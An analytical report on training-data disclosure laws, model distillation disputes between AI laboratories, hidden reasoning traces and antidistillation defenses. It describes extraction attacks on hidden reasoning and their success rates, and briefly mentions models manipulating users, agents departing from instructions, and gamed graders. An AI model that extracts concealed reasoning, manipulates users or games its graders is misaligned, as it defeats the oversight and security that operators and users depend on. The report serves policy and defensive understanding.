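On free speech, the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give people facts about a product they might use. His example, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, is a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical or scientific data before relying on it. He chose the intermediate standard and wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under it, though not a likelihood. He added that further evidence might show such summaries to be of limited use to consumers. On vagueness, he pointed out that a list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary" and that xAI itself used the word "dataset" without difficulty.

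xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief in May, it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The two sides describe the same summary very differently. California's lawyers say that a general description is enough and that xAI has still not named a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

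Several AI researchers and two policy organizations filed a brief supporting California, as reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They argue that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination, as well as personal and illegal material. The concern is justified, but a summary on the twelve topics would seldom show whether the data contains such material. The researchers who found test questions in Olmo 3's data had to search the actual documents.

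The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers must still post their summaries. A ruling would cover only the temporary injunction, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

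The outcome could affect other laws too. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that xAI wants the courts to limit the lenient *Zauderer* standard to advertising that might mislead, or to speech that proposes a sale. That would put California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in doubt. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information.

### The European template

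The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Wan and colleagues note that it applies even to companies that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and that penalties became possible in August 2026.

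The template has a separate section on synthetic data, which specifically mentions distillation. Providers must state whether they trained the model on data that they generated with AI or had others generate for them. If they did, they must list the types of content and name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. They must also give some information about any other models they used, including their own unreleased ones.

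This goes further than AB 2013, because outsiders who know which model was the teacher can use it themselves, check its license or test it for unwanted traits. A company that used only its own internal model as the teacher would reveal less, since outsiders could not test that model.

The template is otherwise general. Providers give the amount of text in very broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. R1's SFT set, at about 4.3 billion tokens, would fall into the same range as a dataset a thousand times its size. The section on processing mainly covers copyright and the removal of illegal content. According to an introductory passage of the AI Act, the summary should be comprehensive without being technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets.

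Regulators can find out more than the public. The Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation, including how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office must keep it confidential.

### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

While xAI was fighting disclosure in one court, it was also suing OpenAI in another. The suit, filed in federal court in San Francisco in September 2025, alleged that OpenAI had hired away xAI's employees to get its trade secrets, including source code. The court dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it described departing employees who had copied files but did not adequately allege that OpenAI had encouraged them or used what they took. The court allowed xAI to file a new version, and the suit ended in another dismissal in June.

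The difficulty was showing that OpenAI itself was liable. An employee who takes confidential files may have broken the law, but the new employer is liable only if it acquired, used or disclosed the secrets and knew or should have known that they were stolen. Such use is hard to detect in a data pipeline. If an engineer remembered that a filter had failed at xAI and so never suggested it at OpenAI, no file or line of code would show it. California also generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor, so people can carry this kind of knowledge from one laboratory to another.

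### How much of a pipeline the rules reveal

The two disclosure laws require companies to publish different, limited information about their training data. The table shows how they apply to the main parts of a reasoning pipeline.

| Part of the pipeline | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model generated data | Yes | Yes |
| Which model wrote it | Not expressly | Yes, if it is on the market |
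| Where the seed problems came from | In general terms | In general terms, with large public datasets named |
| Size | General ranges | Very broad ranges |
| Prompts and code | No | No |
| Filters | Whether the developer processed the data, and why | Mainly for copyright and illegal content |
| Verifiers and environments | Not expressly | Not expressly |

Neither law requires companies to disclose enough for a competitor to rebuild a pipeline. Companies can keep their prompts, settings and graders private, along with the experiments that led to them. DeepSeek's voluntary papers contain far more of this information than either summary would. xAI's fears are more plausible for sources of human-written data, because knowing a source's name can be enough for a competitor to copy the advantage. For generated data, the most revealing fact a company must publish is the name of the teacher model,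 which is required in Europe.

The weak requirements also limit what the public can learn. Readers of a summary can find out that a company used synthetic data, as nearly every developer of reasoning models does, but not whether the verifiers were sound, whether the environments rewarded cheating or whether test questions ended up in the training set. To check those things, outsiders would need the data itself, or an auditor with confidential access to it.

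## Hidden reasoning and the dispute over distillation

A company can keep its prompts, filters and graders private, but selling access to a model means giving customers the model's outputs, and any output could be used as training data. For example, a customer who asks the model to fix a program gets a worked solution to a programming task, and one who asks which of two essays is better gets a label that could help train a grader.

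*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists four ways a rival can use such outputs. The rival can have the model write tasks and answers, collect the model's reasoning, use the model to clean other training data, or have it grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Open pipelines use teacher and judge models in the same ways, under licenses that allow it.

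### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares training methods by how much feedback they give. In reinforcement learning, the student gets one right-or-wrong result per attempt, which carries at most one bit of information however long the attempt was. The result doesn't show whether a wrong sum came from doing the steps in the wrong order or from a slip in the arithmetic. A teacher's final answer adds little, because it mainly lets a verifier mark the attempt right or wrong. A full trace gives the student a target for every token, and training corrects the student most where it was least likely to write that token itself. An average-length trace in OpenThoughts3 has about 11,600 targets, though many are easy to predict and teach little.

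Imitation has its own weaknesses. Lu likens it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it has no example of how to recover. The student can also copy the teacher's confident style without matching its accuracy.

Even so, a student model may not need many traces. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project called O1 Journey, in which a base model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of traces outperformed o1-preview, the first public version of o1. OpenThoughts paid just under a cent for each of R1's answers, and at that price 30,000 traces would cost less than $300.

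### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on November 20, 2026, describes an experiment on how much a student model gains from exact reasoning traces. A teacher from OpenAI's Astra class of models carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model on this work, one with the reasoning summaries that users can see and the other with the exact traces. Both copies then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

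The scores below come from a report in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 13.9% | 20.3% |
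| ExploitBench | After | Maximum (about 520,000 tokens) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Maximum (about 520,000 tokens) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on exact traces did better when it could use many tokens to reason. When the token limit was low, it did worse on ExploitBench, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length and ran out.

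OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits how much capability a rival can copy. The table supports this, but it also shows how much a rival could do without the traces. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro, where it had started near zero. Hiding traces seems more likely to delay a rival that can run its own reinforcement learning than to stop it.

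The experiment used one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI says it will test others. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. Exact traces are normally much longer than summaries, so the two versions of the student may also have learned from different amounts of text. Still, the result agrees with an experiment by OpenThoughts, which has no need to keep its traces secret. When OpenThoughts cut the passages of reconsideration from its traces, its student's average score fell by almost half.

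### The reasons for hiding traces

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's reasoning traces. Another was that it wanted to monitor them for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to follow its content rules or please its customers. Unedited traces can contain things a company would rather not show the public, so it hid them.

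A company that wants to monitor its model's reasoning has a reason to leave the traces unedited, but it doesn't need to hide them. DeepSeek shows R1's traces, and anyone can monitor those. OpenAI's argument for hiding traces also depends on its unwillingness to publish text that it hasn't trained to be presentable.

In 2026 companies have put more weight on safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* that a student can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The OpenThoughts student is a small example, since it became much more willing to answer dangerous requests after training on harmless reasoning problems. In OpenAI's comparison, the teacher had done only permitted, defensive work, yet its traces made the student better at attacking software. A company therefore can't remove the danger just by refusing harmful requests.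 But the same worry applies to any capable model with open weights, however it was made, because users can train its safeguards away.

### Terms of use, filters and account checks

Trade-secret law lets a competitor study a product it obtained lawfully, so companies rely first on contract terms that forbid this. OpenAI's revised usage policies took effect on the day it published its report. According to 日本時事新聞, they ban using OpenAI's models or outputs to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data, if the aim is to build a model that replaces OpenAI's own. They also ban attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Both bans apply to people who do the work for someone else.

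These terms cover much more than copying answers. For example, OpenThoughts used GPT-4o-mini to grade the difficulty of its programming questions. A similar project would now have to work out whether its finished model counts as a replacement for OpenAI's models.

The first technical protection is to show a summary in place of the reasoning trace. OpenAI also trains its models to decline requests for their hidden reasoning, and separate classifiers check requests and outputs. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original protections and 0.2% of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The tests used other models as attackers, so they don't show how often a well-funded group of people would succeed.

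A single distillation request often looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Companies therefore look for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive requests across accounts. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That estimate presumably covers only the distillation Anthropic can detect.

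### Altering the output

A company could instead show its traces but change them so that they teach poorly. Antidistillation sampling does this while the teacher is writing. It relies on a small stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, and a set of test problems:

1. The company makes two slightly altered copies of the proxy, one nudged toward doing worse on the test problems and one toward doing better.
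2. For each possible next token *x*, it compares the probabilities that the two copies assign:

   Δ(*x*) = [log *p*(worse copy writes *x*) − log *p*(better copy writes *x*)] / 2ε,

   where ε is the size of the nudge. A positive value means that learning to write *x* at this point would probably harm the student.
3. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to

   *p*(teacher writes *x*) × exp(λΔ(*x*)),

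   where λ sets the strength of the defense.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between two good tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second token's probability rises to 64%. The reader doesn't notice, because both tokens make sense. But a strong setting can ruin the text for all readers, because a nonsense token with a probability of only 0.1% would rise to about 52% if its λΔ were 7 and λΔ were 0 for every other token.

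Antidistillation sampling is meant to harm the student more than random noise does, for the same loss to the teacher. Its developers give the example of a teacher that scores 72% on the knowledge test MMLU and whose student reaches 52%. Making the teacher's choices more random lowers the teacher's score by about 4 points and hardly affects the student's.

Besides lowering accuracy, the method can make reasoning traces harder to follow. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that it often produces ungrammatical traces with meaningless tokens and loops of repeated text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports cases where the final answer was still right but the reasoning became incoherent or switched languages. For a user trying to check the answer, such a trace would be less useful than a faithful summary.

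Newer methods try to do less visible damage to the traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* takes into account that a few sentences in a trace matter far more than the rest, and reports that its altered traces remain coherent. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* describes a method that rewords the traces without changing the teacher model, which made them less useful for training students of up to 32 billion parameters. It is uncertain how long such effects last, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defenses can lose their effect once the student is trained further.

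### The allegations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The shares in the table are calculated from Anthropic's minimum figures.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
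| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders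 can't check the attribution.

More accusations followed. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In July, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. US agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on September 8. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models and attributed the core of it to people connected with Moonshot.

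### Theft or ordinary practice

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the June accusation was reported. Some researchers also criticized the White House accusation against Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that they saw no evidence for it and that some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's new model.

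Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate, and says the leading laboratories distill their own models. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the use of Claude from China, where it does not sell access. If its allegations are true, other companies' authorized distillation doesn't excuse that conduct.

The accusers have a harder time answering the charge that they built their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Anthropic settled a copyright suit for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic now makes much the same distinction when it criticizes its rivals, accepting their training method but objecting to how they got the material. This makes its position more consistent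 than its critics suggest, but by the same standard, Anthropic was wrong to get books the way it did.

### What users and researchers lose

Customers usually pay for the hidden tokens. If a model writes an 11,600-token trace and a 400-token answer, the customer sees 3% of that text, plus a summary. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that people who run agents need to see the full trace. A trace isn't always a reliable account of what the model is doing, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, people may step in later, possibly after the agent has deleted something important.

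The company can still read the full traces and run its own monitors on them. It sees far more cases than any one customer and can train its monitors on past failures. But it does not know what each customer wanted. An agent that changes a shared customer list may be doing its job or making a serious mistake, and the customer can better judge which.

The protections also affect customers who have no interest in distillation. With OpenAI's newest models, editing an earlier part of a conversation discards the reasoning that followed it. The model then has to reason again, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the history, and it offers a way to shorten a long conversation without losing the reasoning. Anthropic says its filters wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and it charges for the requests it stops. According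 to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's report does not give a comparable error rate.

When a company hides a model's reasoning, researchers can't check the company's claims about it. They can't test whether a summary matches the trace, or look for signs that the model recognized a benchmark question. They can do this work on open models such as R1, but results from one model may not hold for another.

### How much of a rival's progress distillation can explain

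CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of Ai2 that the 16 million exchanges with Claude in the alleged campaigns contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS points out that even a third of this would be far more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. By DeepSeek's own figures, that set was smaller, at about 4.3 billion tokens.

The comparison is misleading for DeepSeek, because the three companies did not collect equal shares. Lambert's estimate works out at roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the exchanges were of similar length at all three companies, the totals would be:

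| Company | Estimated tokens | Compared with Epoch AI's estimate of R1's SFT set (6.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |

DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be fewer than the examples it used for R1, by either count of those examples. They could still have been valuable, because Claude graded answers in some of them, and a good grader can influence many more training examples than it writes. But it is hard to attribute most of DeepSeek's progress to them. R1-Zero had learned to reason through reinforcement learning without any traces from a teacher model, although its base model's training data included some web pages with answers by OpenAI's models.

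The volume of MiniMax's campaign and its reported switch to a new Claude model within a day make a large contribution from distillation more plausible. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it were not worthwhile. It adds that China's industry for expert-made data and training environments is less developed, which would make outputs from American models more useful there. This evidence is indirect. A company may run a large campaign because access costs little, and then find that only a small part of the data helps.

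Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if science and programming skills are easier to copy, but so could a decision to spend limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS acknowledges that a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the companies has the data to run this test. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accusers have not quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector.

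The new protections may provide a rough test. If Anthropic has cut the collection of its data by 90% or more, and OpenAI's defenses work outside its own tests, companies that depended on those outputs should find it harder to keep pace with new American models. Changes in chip supply and in the companies' own methods would make the result harder to interpret. The companies could also turn to the open models that already supply most public reasoning datasets.

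## Whether a secret pipeline gives a lasting advantage

A laboratory can keep its prompts, finished tasks and failed experiments secret, as well as its reasoning traces. Delaying rivals by a few months may be worth a lot of money to a company that sells the best model. But the advantage lasts only if rivals can't work out the secret, copy it or buy a substitute before newer models make it outdated.

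### What a rival could find, copy or buy

| Part of the pipeline | Working it out | Copying it | Buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Easy, from published papers | Easy | Unnecessary |
| Exact prompts and filters | Possible with many experiments | Through a leak or former staff | Seldom for sale |
| Finished data | Easier in mathematics and code than in expert work | Through a leak, or partly by distillation | From vendors, unless the deal was exclusive |
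| Knowledge of what failed | Only by repeating the failures | Through former staff | By hiring |
| Computing power and staff | Does not apply | Impossible | At great cost |

The general method is mostly public. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the leading laboratories probably build coding tasks by collecting old fixes from code repositories and by adding artificial bugs. Researchers have published both techniques. SWE-rebench, a public pipeline that collects old fixes, turned 450,000 pull requests into 21,336 tasks, not many fewer than the 24,667 code tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2.

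Exact prompts and filters take longer to find, but they suit a particular model. In the OpenThoughts experiments, skipping verification helped a 7-billion-parameter student model and harmed a 32-billion-parameter one. A company that stole a rival's settings would still have to test them on its own model. Finished tasks may not transfer well either, because tasks chosen for one model's pass rate may be too easy or too hard for another.

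It is harder for outsiders to learn what failed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) uses the example of Qwen3's 3,995 questions for reinforcement learning, which had to be new to the model, varied, and as hard as possible without being out of reach. Finding this small set took extensive filtering and many trial runs, which aren't apparent from its size. Patel and Kourabi concluded that high-quality data is "the moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily overcome. Their example shows that such data takes a lot of work to find, but a rival with similar computing power could still search for its own.

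A rival that learns a pipeline's secrets still needs computing power and staff to use them. A company with few chips could obtain a million tasks but be unable to run enough attempts at them.

### What exclusive deals show

Barber and Denain's interviews provide prices for a mostly private market. Several interviewees put the usual cost of a task at $200 to $2,000, with a few complex software tasks costing $20,000. Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

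The higher price of exclusive tasks is weaker evidence that secrecy is worthwhile than it seems, because a seller that gives up its other customers has to charge more just to make up for the lost sales. For example, a task might cost $1,000 without exclusivity and $4,500 with it.

| Laboratories that would have bought the shared task | Seller's income from sharing | Extra income from the exclusive deal |
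|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| 5 | $5,000 | −$500 |

If five laboratories would have bought the task, the whole premium compensates the seller for lost sales, and the seller still loses money. If only one laboratory would have bought it, most of the price pays for something other than lost sales. Kourabi and Patel report that nearly all environment companies have at most three customers, which suggests that the premium exceeds the lost sales. However, most of these companies work under exclusive contracts, which themselves keep the number of customers low.

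The buyer's choice is more informative. A laboratory that paid $4,500 for an exclusive task, when it could have bought the same task without exclusivity for $1,000, must have expected exclusivity to be worth at least $3,500. But the two tasks may differ, since a vendor may build an exclusive one to the customer's specifications. The laboratory could also be wrong about what exclusivity is worth.

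Exclusivity also raises the total cost of using a task by a smaller proportion than it raises the purchase price. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the environment company Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. With that included, the $1,000 task costs $3,400 if shared and $6,900 if exclusive, about twice as much. A rich laboratory might pay this as a precaution, without much evidence that the secret matters. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

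High prices don't guarantee good data either. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data vendors, reports that laboratories there have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and run experiments to see what it contributes. They have blacklisted some suppliers whose data they found disorganized.

Laboratories have also moved more of the work in-house. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave three reasons: to avoid paying vendors' profit margins, to hide training priorities, and to use their own expertise in fields such as AI research. Only the second is about secrecy. For example, a rival that learned of a large order for biology tasks could start work on its own biology tasks before the resulting model appeared.

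The clearest sign that laboratories value secrecy came in 2025, when Meta invested in Scale AI, which had earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and was then one of the largest data contractors. According to Kourabi and Patel, several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta could not see what data they wanted most. This shows that they feared a leak to a direct competitor, but not how much a leak would have harmed them.

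### The Mercor breach

A leak occurred in spring 2026, when hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to create training data. Its customers included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack came through LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attackers released two infected versions of the library on March 27, which stayed online for about 40 minutes.

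Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). There were unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

The hackers said they had taken roughly four terabytes of data. The Next Web lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. None of this is described as a training dataset, although the code or database could contain task instructions or grading rules. Grading rules would show a rival what a laboratory considers a good answer, which is harder to work out from the finished model.

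Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the data stolen from Mercor. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the asking price was less than 16 hours of their pay. Neither figure measures what the data is worth to a laboratory, and the price might have been a bargain. Stolen data is cheap partly because the buyer can't inspect it properly and risks a lawsuit by using it. Kannegieter acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much training data or process information was stolen.

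Mercor survived the breach. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers. These customers may have concluded that little of value had leaked, or they may have had no other supplier that could provide as many experts.

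### How quickly rivals matched o1 and R1

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the proprietary models when it came out on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024, so DeepSeek took a little over four months to match it.

DeepSeek had taken longer to catch up with the previous kind of model. Its V3 nearly matched GPT-4o on a composite benchmark score from SemiAnalysis in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The two comparisons use different tests, and DeepSeek could build R1 on V3. Still, they give no sign that OpenAI's secrecy about o1 delayed DeepSeek for unusually long. A company can hardly sell a reasoning model without revealing that one is possible, and when OpenAI announced o1, it also revealed the most useful fact, that large-scale reinforcement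 learning on reasoning works.

DeepSeek kept R1's training samples private, yet by June 2025 Open-R1 and OpenThoughts had used public data to train models that matched or beat one of DeepSeek's distilled models. They didn't need the private samples, because they could generate new ones with R1. This shows that a private dataset offers little protection once the model that produced it is public, though a company that keeps both private is better protected.

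Public data seems to have caught up more slowly with the best private systems. NVIDIA's open recipe for mathematical proofs reached gold-medal level at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after an experimental OpenAI model did so at the 2025 contest. This example covers only one field, and the recipe relied on a DeepSeek model to write the proofs.

### Shared vendors and moving staff

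A laboratory doesn't have to discover its competitors' methods if it can hire the same vendor. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest American data companies, also sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai. They think access to such environments contributed greatly to the progress of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. The estimate covers many services, with no separate figure for environments.

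A vendor with several customers can reserve particular tasks for one of them, but its employees learn from every project what makes a task useful and which graders a model can fool. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often the first customer of a new environment company and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. The vendor could apply the same advice to environments for its next customer.

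Kourabi and Patel also think Anthropic wants many vendors so that competition will turn environments into a cheap commodity. That strategy fits poorly with the idea that unique environments keep a laboratory ahead. But Anthropic also signs exclusive contracts with these vendors. It may care less about how a vendor builds environments than about which tasks it gets and how much they cost.

Employees also carry knowledge between companies. After Meta's investment, some of Scale's staff joined Meta's AI group, mostly in leadership positions. In China, Li Kuan trained models and created training material for Alibaba's Qwen before founding UniPat, a data company. Huxiu reports that in September 2026, when UniPat was less than a year old, it was said to be discussing an investment that would value it at $2.5 billion. Alibaba and its competitor Tencent were reportedly among the investors.

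People who change jobs can take their knowledge of failed experiments with them, but one person usually knows only part of a large pipeline, and that knowledge becomes outdated as models improve. Hiring a few people from a rival is therefore a good way to avoid the rival's mistakes, but it isn't enough to reproduce the rival's whole dataset.

### What the lag of open-weight models measures

To measure how far open-weight models are behind, Raschka takes an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day each day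 because no better open-weight model appeared.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of about four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Open models may do better on public benchmarks because their training data contains similar or identical questions, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag.

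Even a lag of ten months would suggest that secrets do not stop competitors from catching up for long. But these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they provide little evidence about open data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

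Moonshot and Anthropic both keep most of their training data private, so comparing Kimi with Claude means comparing two largely secret pipelines. The comparison shows that Moonshot was no more than a few months behind despite Anthropic's secrecy, but it does not show that a team with only public data could have done as well.

Several other things affect the lag:

- **Computing power.** The leading American companies have more of it than their Chinese rivals, so some of the gap would remain even if everyone had the same data.
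- **Distillation.** If the American allegations are true, some Chinese laboratories caught up partly by training on Claude's outputs. Without that help the lag might be longer.
- **Unreleased models.** Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is also longer.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, compared with 93 for Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon has far more money and computing power than Moonshot. Experience with data and training probably explains some of the difference. Amazon may also have designed Ergo to be cheap to run, or made less use of other companies' outputs. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each of these factors contributed.

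### Data that rivals cannot make again

A company is more likely to keep an advantage if its data comes from a source competitors don't have, such as its own customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open ones by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. A rival can copy this method but won't have the feedback from those users. The laboratory also gets new data every day, so a single leak would not end its advantage.

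Some companies that are not laboratories are also in this position. Kourabi and Patel report that Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, used customer data to train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Google could learn from how people use its document and spreadsheet software, although Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow it down.

Some of this material is for sale. According to Huxiu, sellers have offered Chinese laboratories records of user behavior for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (roughly $140 to $430), and complete records of work tasks can cost about 10,000 yuan. When the founder of one profitable app company asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend advised selling data instead of making products.

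Old company archives have also become valuable as raw material for environments. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news summary, says that Google outbid Mercor for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines. Google paid $10 million for 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and 176,000 employee records, or less than two cents per message. No one can generate another archive of how a real airline worked, but according to the summary, no company has published a test comparing such data with the alternatives. If agents train equally well on invented companies, owning the real archive gives little advantage.

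### Why some companies publish anyway

NVIDIA has the clearest commercial reason to publish. It sells the processors that many developers use for training, so free datasets and recipes can increase its sales even when they help competitors of its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money mainly from access to their models, so they would not get this benefit.

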